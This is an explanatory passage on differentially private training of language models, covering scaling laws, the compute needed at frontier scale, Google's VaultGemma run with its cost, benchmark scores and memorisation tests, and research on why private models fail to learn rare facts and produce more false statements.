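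Many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps came within 1% of the lowest loss, so the choice doesn't have to be exact. Batch size seemed to matter most. Among settings that do equally well, the smallest model is usually the best choice because it takes less compute to run after training. In the cases McKenna and colleagues examined, increasing the batch beyond its best size at a fixed ε eventually raised both the loss and the exposure to membership inference.

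### Where more compute stops helping

More compute keeps reducing the loss in ordinary training as long as there is fresh text, but in private training the gains nearly stop at a point that depends on ε and the number of people in the training data.

The extreme case, in which every batch contains the whole dataset of N people, explains why. By averaging the readings from all T steps, an attacker then gets a gap of √T/σ standard deviations between "present" and "absent". If the privacy budget allows a gap of g, then σ has to be √T/g, and the noise-batch ratio is

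√T / (g × N).

The formula gives an approximate floor on the noise-batch ratio, since smaller batches leave at least about this much noise. Only more people, a higher ε or fewer steps can lower the floor. While batches are a tiny fraction of the data, doubling their size nearly halves the ratio. As the ratio approaches the floor, doubling the batch requires almost double the σ, so each step takes twice the compute but the ratio barely falls. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule from *How to DP-fy ML* that this happens at a batch size of roughly N × √(ε/T).

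The table gives some of the results for ε = 4. The fourth column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave the correct hidden token.

| People | Compute where gains stop (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Best model size | Examples per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 6.65 | 0.13% | 4.6 million | 4,100 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10^18 | 4.62 | 1% | 19 million | 23,000 |
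| 10 million | 3.8 × 10^20 | 2.81 | 6% | 49 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10^22 | 1.66 | 19% | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.23 | 29% | 330 million | 880,000 |

For ten million people, the best run has 11,000 steps. Under the rule, returns start to diminish at a batch size of about 190,000, which is close to the 220,000 in the table.

Training on more people's data can make up for a lower ε. At δ = 10^-8, the allowed gap g is about 0.7 for ε = 4 and about 7 for ε = 64. The floor is therefore the same for 100 million people at ε = 4 as for ten million at ε = 64, and the predicted loss is 1.66 in both cases. Having ten times as many people thus allows a useful privacy guarantee at the same predicted loss, whereas ε = 64 hardly limits membership inference.

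The exact stopping points are uncertain because the curves are nearly flat near them. For 100 million people at ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues give about 10^20 FLOP in one place and 5.2 × 10^21 in another.

With data from a billion people, the best model size stays at 330 million parameters, the size of BertLarge, and raising ε from 4 to 64 only lowers the loss from 1.23 to 1.20. These results probably reflect the limits of the experiment rather than those of privacy. By the rule above, batches of up to about 6 million should still have helped, and a study with larger models might have found further gains.

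### How far to trust the predictions

The biggest simplification is using small batches in place of large ones. McKenna and colleagues tested it by training their smallest model with batches from 128 to 8,192 at the same noise-batch ratio. Larger batches did slightly better with very little noise, as expected, but smaller batches did better when there was more noise. At a ratio of about 1 in 33,000, the loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. The researchers ruled out several possible causes and saw the same effect in separate code with a different kind of model, but couldn't explain it. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, which suggests that 1,024 is a fair but imperfect substitute for much larger batches.

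The predictions also assume fresh text at every step. The actual runs made slightly less than one pass over the data, but the recommended runs can use each person's contribution hundreds of times, or about 240 times for ten million people at ε = 4. McKenna and colleagues say their results apply best when each person supplies an endless stream of text and the guarantee covers the whole person. If each person supplies only one passage, losses will probably be higher than predicted.

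Google's VaultGemma team refitted the law before training their model. According to the technical report *VaultGemma*, they made three changes:

- For each model size and noise-batch ratio, they trained with seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the final losses. The lowest point of the parabola gave the best learning rate.
- They trained separate models for five different numbers of steps, instead of reading intermediate losses from one long run. An unfinished run can make short training look worse than it is.
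- They used the fitted curves to generate a dense grid of losses, and interpolated within that grid.

The refitted law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. This is good evidence that the method works for a modern next-token model with a billion parameters, although it comes from only one run. Loss is also a weak indicator of which abilities a model has.

No later work seems to have replaced *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. It is still the most recent scaling-law study that *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work.

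### Private training at frontier scale

Under McKenna and colleagues' law, training a billion-parameter model optimally might require data from a billion people, a loose ε of about 10 and around 10^23 FLOP. VaultGemma, with a much stricter ε of 2 per sequence, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the compute in the example. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020.

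Not every frontier model is that large. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Responding in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. Anthropic has not confirmed these figures.

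| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, usual rule | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| Private model, McKenna and colleagues' example | 10^23 | 1 billion | 17 trillion | 17,000 |
| Claude Opus 4, Nesov's guess | 7 × 10^25 | 450 billion active | 27 trillion | 60 |

Training the private model takes about 800 times the compute of training an ordinary model of the same size. It also uses almost as many tokens as training the frontier model, which has 450 times as many active parameters, though the frontier model's figures are guesses.

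Extending the example to a trillion parameters gives a very rough idea of how much compute and data private frontier training would need. By the √M guide, the batches and the number of people would both have to be 32 times larger. With the same number of steps, compute would rise 32,000-fold to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the estimate for Grok 4. Keeping 17,000 tokens per parameter would instead take 10^29 FLOP, 200 times the Grok 4 estimate.

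If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold per year, it would reach the lower figure a little over a year after Grok 4 and the higher one after about three years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. A developer might therefore be able to get enough compute for private training, but the same compute would produce a much better model with ordinary training.

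The number of people would be the first limit, since 32 times a billion is 32 billion, about four times the world's population. Using data from a tenth as many people would mean raising ε from 10 to well over 100.

These estimates could be far too high or too low, because a trillion parameters is a thousand times as many as in the largest private model used to test the law. The main table has no entries above about 780 million parameters, so it can't be used to make a prediction at that size. If the loss from noise grew only with M^0.07, the same noise-batch ratio would add 1.6 times as much loss to a trillion-parameter model as to a billion-parameter one, and far fewer people might be enough. Extending the law to ten billion parameters seems reasonable with some new experiments, but nobody has shown that it holds at frontier scale.

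Mixture-of-experts models might do worse than the estimates suggest, because their compute depends only on the active parameters, while DP-SGD adds noise to all parameters. Nesov's guess assumes that one parameter in eight is active, which implies about 3.6 trillion parameters in total. By the √M guide, the noise vector would be 60 times as long as for a billion-parameter model.

Lack of data already limits training on smaller private datasets. With ten million people and ε = 4, the gains from more compute stop at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of Grok 4's training compute. A company with records on ten million customers could easily afford that much, but buying more chips would barely improve its model.

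A developer can get more records from the same text by choosing a smaller privacy unit. VaultGemma's 12.7 billion training sequences, for example, outnumber the people alive. Getting 32 times as many sequences of the same length would still require about 400 trillion tokens, roughly 15 times Nesov's guess for a frontier model. Cutting the text into shorter sequences would create more records but weaken the guarantee for whole documents.

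## VaultGemma, a language model pretrained privately from scratch

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. The company trained it from random weights, using DP-SGD for every update. Google's model card describes it as the largest open language model pretrained this way at the time of its release.

No larger language model pretrained privately from scratch appears to have been released since VaultGemma. Google's product page *VaultGemma* lists only the one-billion-parameter size. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale. *FlashDP* used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, but only to test training speed on four GPUs, far too few to fully pretrain a model of that size.

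### How Google set up the run

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1 billion |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU v6e chips |

In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna explain that the team started with a model size of one billion parameters, then used the scaling law to find how much compute it needed and how to divide that compute between batch size, steps and sequence length. Several combinations had nearly the same predicted loss, so the exact values in the table are partly a matter of convenience.

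VaultGemma's training data is the mixture of web pages, code and science articles that Google assembled for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, its 2024 family of open models. The two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 needed only 2 trillion tokens. A larger dataset helps private training because each sequence then enters fewer batches. With the smaller dataset, a sequence would be 6.5 times as likely to be in any one batch, and the average leakage per step would be about 42 times as high for the same noise.

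Google trained VaultGemma on sequences of 1,024 tokens, although Gemma 2 can process 8,192 at once. Shorter sequences need less compute each, so Google could use more of them per batch. If it had cut the same text into 8,192-token sequences and processed the same number of tokens per step, each batch would have held an eighth as many sequences, and the noise-batch ratio would have been eight times as high. The drawback is that the finished model can process only 1,024 tokens at once, while Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size, can process 32,000.

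According to the technical report *VaultGemma*, each TPU (Google's own type of AI chip) computed and clipped the gradients of four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times per update. With 2,048 chips, each update could therefore include up to 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences. The report also gives the chip layout as 2 × 16 × 16, which would be 512 chips, but only 2,048 fits the batch size. If the software stored each gradient at four bytes per entry, four gradients took up 16 GB of the chip's 32 GB of memory, which may be why it didn't process more at once. Clipping whole gradients also avoids the trouble that ghost clipping has with VaultGemma's tied weights.

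Each of the 64 rounds added independent noise with one-eighth of the standard deviation that DP-SGD requires. The variances of independent draws add up, so the 64 draws together give exactly the required noise.

Google began by loading batches of equal size, then switched to truncated Poisson subsampling to get the same privacy guarantee with less noise. An average batch filled 98.8% of the 524,288 places, and dummy examples filled the rest. The batch size had a standard deviation of about 720, so the capacity was almost nine standard deviations above the average, and the chance of an overflow was around 1 in 10^18 per step. The team drew the batches during training to avoid preparing them in a separate step, and saw no significant slowdown.

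Each sequence entered about four batches on average over the whole run. Because the draws were random, some sequences entered more, and about 1.7% of all sequences, or roughly 215 million, probably entered none.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the training of the weights but not the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google reused the tokenizer it had built without DP for Gemma and Gemini. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by counting which strings are frequent in a large body of text, so an unusual entry, such as a username, would show that the string was common in that text. The risk to any one document is small because a string that appears only once has almost no chance of becoming a token.

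The privacy accounting covers only the final training run, but some of Google's other choices also depended on data. Google chose the mixture of sources for Gemma 2 by training and comparing test models, and it used the scaling-law runs to help choose VaultGemma's settings. These choices amount to a few numbers, so they can hardly reveal much about any one sequence.

Repeated text is a bigger gap, because the privacy accounting treats every copy as a separate record. Google repeated documents more often when they came from sources it gave more weight, so those sources may have the weakest protection. The limit of seven copies also applies only to copies that Google's sampling made. A press release reprinted by fifty websites could enter the mixture as fifty different documents, each of which could then be repeated.

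Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many. The model has to learn common facts, such as that Paris is in France, to be useful.

### What the run cost

Multiplying 100,000 steps by 517,989 sequences per step and 1,024 tokens per sequence gives 5.3 × 10^13 tokens, or about four passes over the data. That takes about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. The next table compares this with Google's ordinary models, using the sizes and token counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 2* (2024).

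| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 53 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 |

Training VaultGemma took about 27 times as much compute as training Gemma 3 1B, and nearly three quarters as much as a model with nine times as many parameters.

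The figures for the ordinary models are too low, however, because Google trained all three by distillation. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to the possible next tokens, instead of learning only from the token that actually came next. The figures omit the compute needed to run the teacher over the training text. If the teacher for Gemma 3 1B had 27 billion parameters, for example, running it over 2 trillion tokens would have taken another 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and VaultGemma's compute would be less than three times Gemma 3 1B's total.

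Google has not published the price of the run, but it can be estimated roughly. A v6e chip has a top speed of 918 trillion operations per second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*. At that speed, 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 97,000 chip-hours. Real training runs reach only a fraction of the top speed, called utilisation.

Private training probably lowered utilisation here. The arithmetic for one sequence takes at least 6.7 milliseconds at top speed. Writing a 4 GB gradient to the chip's memory and reading it back takes another 4.9 milliseconds, and the chip can do only part of this while it calculates. Communication between chips was probably a smaller problem, since Google Cloud reports that it lost almost no efficiency when it spread training of a 70-billion-parameter model over 36 groups of 256 chips. The estimate below assumes a utilisation of 20% to 40%.

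Prices for the chip start at $2.70 per hour, or $1.22 with a three-year commitment, in Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2.70 | Cost at $1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480,000 | 10 | $1.3 million | $590,000 |
| 40% | 240,000 | 5 | $650,000 | $300,000 |

An outside customer would therefore have paid between $300,000 and $1.3 million for the final run. Google's own cost was presumably lower. The estimate excludes staff, failed attempts and the many smaller runs used to fit the scaling law. On the same assumptions, at 40% utilisation and $2.70 per hour, training Gemma 3 1B would have cost about $25,000, plus whatever it cost to run its teacher model.

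These are small sums for a large AI company. At this scale, the quality of the resulting model is a bigger obstacle to private pretraining than the price.

### How good the model is

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the guessing column gives the score for picking answers at random.

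| Test | Task | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | easier school science questions | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-C | harder school science questions | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a description continues | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SIQA | social situations | 33 | 46.2 | not given | 49.3 |
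| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA | trivia, with no answers to choose from | 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

Google's summary that the model is about five years behind ordinary ones is slightly generous. GPT-2 was almost six years old when VaultGemma came out, and it scored higher on three of the six tests used for both models. VaultGemma was clearly ahead only on TriviaQA. The two models tied on BoolQ, but that means little because a model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%.

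GPT-2's largest lead over VaultGemma is on ARC-C, but that score may be an error, because GPT-2 did slightly better than Gemma 3 1B on these harder science questions despite scoring 20 points lower on the easier ones. On the other five tests, VaultGemma averages 46.4 and GPT-2 averages 47.5, so it is fair to call the two models "comparable".

Other figures in the table are uncertain by a few points. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives Gemma 3 1B scores of 63.2 on BoolQ and 73.8 on PIQA, which are 5.6 and 3.6 points lower than in the VaultGemma comparison. VaultGemma's model card and technical report list the same HellaSwag score for it, but the model card lists ten worked examples in the prompt and the technical report lists none.

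Google calls Gemma 3 1B the non-private counterpart of VaultGemma, but the two differ in much more than privacy. Gemma 3 1B was trained on a newer data mixture with more languages and far fewer tokens, and it was distilled from a teacher model. In an experiment reported in *Gemma 2*, distillation raised a two-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7 with the same number of training tokens. A good part of VaultGemma's deficit could therefore come from training without a teacher. Measuring the effect of clipping and noise alone would require a second VaultGemma with the same data and design, trained without differential privacy, and the technical report describes no such model.

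VaultGemma lacked a teacher partly because of privacy. A teacher trained on the same text without DP would pass on what it had memorised. Removing one sequence from the data could change the teacher, and therefore the targets for every other sequence, so clipping each gradient would no longer limit that sequence's influence. VaultGemma could have used a teacher only if the teacher had been trained with DP or on other data.

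Comparing models of equal size also hides how much better a model the same compute could have produced without privacy. Gemma 2 9B, which took about 40% more compute than VaultGemma, excluding its teacher model, scores 81.9 on HellaSwag and 76.6 on TriviaQA. A developer choosing between private and ordinary training would compare VaultGemma with a model like that, and the gap between them is much larger than five or six years of progress among small models.

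### Two tests of memorisation

Google ran the usual memorisation test on VaultGemma, prompting it with 50 tokens from a training passage and checking whether it produced the next 50. The test covered about a million passages spread evenly over the training sources. Google also counted a passage as approximately memorised if changing up to 10% of the output tokens would make it match the original. It found no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some on this test.

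Finding no memorised text in a million attempts means the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. But the rate was already low without DP. *Gemma 2* reports that its models memorised less than 0.1% of a similar sample. Most passages in a random sample of web text are rare, and language models seldom memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on the kind of text it was most likely to have memorised. They used an existing benchmark of passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The benchmark also includes only passages that a language model could reproduce from some prompt.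 That model was apparently GPT-Neo, an older open model whose tokenizer the benchmark uses. After the researchers converted the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 remained.

| Model | Exact match | Up to 10% of tokens different | Exact match in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
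| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, the share it completed exactly fell to 4.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

The two results are compatible because Google's test mostly measured rare passages, for which the guarantee is strong, while Diwan and colleagues measured repeated ones, for which it is weak. Still, the results together imply that passages like those in the benchmark are very scarce in Google's data. If such passages had made up more than about 1 in 25,000 of Google's sample, and VaultGemma had completed 7.6% of them, Google would probably have found at least one completion. This scarcity is plausible because the benchmark selects its passages strictly and Google filters its data to reduce recitation.

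In one of the paper's examples, VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash when given the first half. A SHA-1 hash is a 40-character string that programmers use to identify a file. It looks random, and half of one contains about 80 bits, too many for any model to guess, so VaultGemma must have learned the second half from its training data.

The guarantee makes this very unlikely for a hash that was in only seven sequences. By the earlier estimate of average leakage, leaking 80 bits would take roughly 220 copies. A hash could well appear that often, because thousands of software projects can list the same package as a dependency. The example therefore doesn't indicate a fault in the proof.

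Matches for most of the other 1,100 passages are harder to interpret. Nobody outside Google knows which of these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, or how often, since the counts are for the Pile. If many were missing, the rate for passages in the training data would be higher than 7.6%. Some matches could also be predictable text that the model completed without memorising it.

To separate the two, Diwan and colleagues would have needed similar passages that VaultGemma could not have seen. In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B exactly completed 0.74% of 50-token passages from its training data and 0.04% of unseen ones, so chance matches of this length seem very rare in ordinary prose. They may be more common in the Pile, which contains a lot of code and standard legal text.

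The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is also a poor measure of how much DP helped. Diwan and colleagues describe the two models as having the same recipe, but they differ in several ways that affect memorisation:

- Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 times as many parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more.
- VaultGemma processed about 27 times as many tokens and went over its data four times, which should increase memorisation.
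- Gemma 2 2B learned by distillation, which seems to reduce it. In one experiment in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model memorised 0.17% of its training examples and a distilled one 0.07%.

Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size, but Meta trained it on different data. The reduction of about 30% is too large to be chance with this many passages, but the true effect of DP on repeated text could be larger or smaller.

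Diwan and colleagues also tried to extract personal information from VaultGemma with 200 short prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone called Mark. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the answer matched a real person. One answer gave a council employee's full name and employer, with an email address that exists.

This is weak evidence of a leak, as the researchers accept. A common first name with a common surname will often match somebody at a large organisation, and work email addresses tend to follow a fixed pattern. The test also used fewer different prompts than it appears to, at most 60, because the researchers combined six templates with ten names. Any repeated prompts added no evidence, because the researchers set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

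## What privately trained models fail to learn

Part of VaultGemma's deficit comes from noise that makes training less efficient, and developers can offset some of that with larger batches or better algorithms. Another part comes from the privacy guarantee itself, which prevents the model from depending heavily on any one record, even though some correct answers appear in only one.

### Answers that appear once

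Suppose a company trains a model to route customer emails to one of ten teams. One training email asks about an old printer that no other email mentions, and nothing else in the data suggests which team handles it. A model trained without that email can only guess, and is right 10% of the time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a private model trained with the email has a chance of at most

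e^ε × (chance of the best guess without the email) + δ.

With ten teams, the limit is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2, and there is no limit once ε is above 2.3. With 10,000 possible answers, the limit at ε = 2 would be only 0.07%. The same formula protects a patient's PIN from reconstruction, because the definition of DP does not distinguish between secrets and useful facts.

Feldman's main argument is that cases like the old printers are often too common overall for the company to accept wrong answers about them. A topic that appears once in 10,000 training emails might make up 1 in 10,000 of all future emails or 1 in 10 million, and one appearance isn't enough to tell which. To get the topics that will come up again right, the model has to learn every topic that appears once, including those that will never come up again.

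Feldman calculated how much error increases when a method fails to fit examples that are the only one of their type. The calculation used a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples were the only one of their type. With ten possible answers, the best possible method had an error of about 15%, and a method that failed to fit these one-off examples had an error about 7 percentage points higher.

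The argument holds only if the type frequencies have a long tail, with many types that each account for roughly one example in the data. The answer for a rare type must also be hard to work out from the other types. If every printer question goes to the hardware team, the model can learn that rule from common printers and apply it to the old printer without depending on any single email.

### Storing details that don't matter

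Feldman's result concerns short answers. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate model has to store nearly all the information in some of its training examples.

One of these tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each of many sources has its own random string of d bits. A training example contains the source's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. At test time, the model receives the name and another beginning of the string, and must predict the next bit. If the training data include only one example from a source, the model has to keep almost all of that example, because it could be tested on any bit. In the version with noise, some of the bits are errors that are useless for prediction, but the model can't distinguish them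 from the correct bits.

For one such example without noise, Brown and colleagues proved that the model must contain at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2α))

bits of information about it on average. Here α is how far the model's error rate may exceed the best possible one, and h(x) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no event with probability x. With d = 1,000 and α = 1%, this is about 430 bits, out of an average length of about 500. A guarantee of ε = 2 with δ = 0 allows an average of at most 2.2 bits about one record, so no private method can come close to the best accuracy on this task.

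They also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on a related task, in which the examples in each group share some fixed features and their other features are random. They then attacked the models using only their answers to queries. When an example was the only one from its group, the attack recovered over 97% of its bits on average.

These proofs assume that the groups are independent, so one source's string gives no information about another's. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. In the proofs, the number of groups also matches the amount of data. With 1,000 equally common groups and 1,000 examples, about 370 groups appear exactly once. With 10,000 examples, the number of groups that appear exactly once is below one on average, and the model can learn which features matter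 by comparing examples.

Web text differs from these tasks in both respects. Words and facts are related to each other, and most facts that people ask about probably appear in many documents. But a larger crawl also brings in new rare facts, so some facts will always appear only once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

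Repeating a fact in a few records removes the theoretical limit on learning it. With 10,000 equally likely answers and ε = 2, group privacy allows a model to answer correctly every time once five records state the fact. In practice a model needs many more. Choosing one answer out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, so by the earlier estimate of average leakage, VaultGemma would need at least about 90 sequences stating the fact to learn it with no prior knowledge of it.

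### False statements after private training

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private models that haven't learned a fact state something false instead of leaving the fact out or saying that they don't know.

They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model whose training data end in 2020, to write a Wikipedia article when given its title. The fine-tuning data included 124 articles on AI topics, most of which GPT-J's training data could not have covered, and 231 newer articles on science, mixed with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles. They used LoRA instead of training all the weights. Another language model scored the results by splitting each generated article into single claims and checking them against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

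| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only, no DP | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the original model's score on AI topics by 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 at ε = 16 and lowered it by 1.3 at ε = 8. Neither private result is clearly different from zero, since each average has a margin of error of about four points. The second row suggests that learning to write in the style of Wikipedia slightly lowers the score on AI topics, so the model with ε = 8 may have learned a few new facts despite its lower score.

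The gaps between the private models and the ordinary one are better established. All four are statistically significant when each generated article counts as a separate observation, but this overstates the evidence because the researchers generated several articles per topic. When they compared only the worst article for each topic, three of the gaps remained significant, but the gap for AI articles at ε = 16 did not (p = 0.08).

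Some of the gap may also come from settings other than the noise. The private runs used batches of 4,096 and the ordinary run used batches of 8, so the private models received about 500 times fewer updates per pass over the data.

Graduate students in computer science then rated claims from 30 pairs of AI articles. Each pair had one article from the ordinary model and one from the model with ε = 16. Both articles had high automatic scores in half of the pairs and low scores in the other half.

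| Human rating | High scores, no DP | High scores, ε = 16 | Low scores, no DP | Low scores, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 51% | 43% | 18% | 17% |
| Claims that the real article supports | 54% | 32% | 19% | 9% |

The human ratings show the same trend as the automatic scores, with a larger drop in supported claims. But the sample is small, and the raters often disagreed with the automatic checker about which claims the article supported.

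The private models made consistent errors. When asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both described it as a video game and repeated invented details about it in several versions of the article. The ordinary model correctly described AlphaEvolve as a model but was wrong about its use.

Private fine-tuning did little harm to GPT-J's existing knowledge. On 250 Wikipedia articles from its original training data, the model scored 29.7 before fine-tuning, 30.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 29.5 and 30.6 after private fine-tuning. None of these differences were significant.

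Ramesh and colleagues ran the same test on VaultGemma, which had no earlier non-private training to fall back on.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |

VaultGemma scored significantly lower than both Gemma models on all three sets, though those models also differ from it in size or training method. Its lead over GPT-2 on AI topics shows that it learned about recent subjects, probably ones that many web pages discuss. On the science articles, VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored about the same (p = 0.75), and GPT-2 did slightly better on the worst article per topic. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 before those articles were written and had excluded Wikipedia from its data.

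### Flatter predictions

One likely reason for the false statements is that private training spreads a model's probability over more tokens. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability for the next token. The private versions of GPT-J needed more tokens than the ordinary one, and the number rose as ε fell.

Flatter predictions don't always cause errors. If the right token is still the most likely one, the model will usually choose it. On articles that GPT-J had seen in pretraining, the likely tokens of the private (ε = 16) and ordinary models overlapped by 71%, and the private model made no more errors than the ordinary one. On the new articles, where the overlap was 62%, the private model had moved probability to different tokens, and more of its claims were false.

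In a toy experiment, Ramesh and colleagues showed how noise alone can make a model generate false statements. They built a model that only counts which word follows which in 200 sampled statements, all of them true. They then added random noise to the counts of all possible word pairs, including pairs that never occurred. The more noise they added, the more false statements the model generated.

Standard measures of quality can fail to detect factual errors. Text from the private versions of GPT-J often had lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable and usually more fluent, even though fewer of its claims were true.

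### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and colleagues measured how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass over the data, for 15 passes. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the training data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, including those that appeared 900 times in total. A GPT-2 trained from random weights did worse, needing 30 appearances per pass even at ε = 1,311, which offers no meaningful privacy protection. For the pretrained model at that ε, the paper reports both 7 and 30 appearances per pass.

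Ramesh and colleagues conclude that real facts seldom recur often enough for a private model to learn them. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they didn't measure how often facts recur in any real text, and the counts depend heavily on the size of the dataset. Each pass had only about 580 training sentences, so a fact that appeared 60 times made up a tenth of the data. The batches held 64 sentences, which at ε = 13 made the noise-batch ratio about 9,000 times as high as VaultGemma's.

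The failure came from adding a lot of noise to small batches, not from the privacy guarantee itself. The invented facts had 30 possible answers, so Feldman's formula sets no limit on learning a fact that appears just once per pass when ε is above 3.4. The result applies more to fine-tuning on a tiny private dataset than to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

### Unequal losses

Private training often reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. The table compares the model's accuracy on 8 with its accuracy on 2.

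| Training | Digit 8 | Digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.2 | 77% | 98% |

A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were large because the model was bad at recognising them. Early in training without clipping, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the digit 8 and below 3 for every other digit. Clipping therefore shrank the gradients of the 8s more, and the noise then obscured much of what remained. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on the digit 8 only to 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining clipping with noise.

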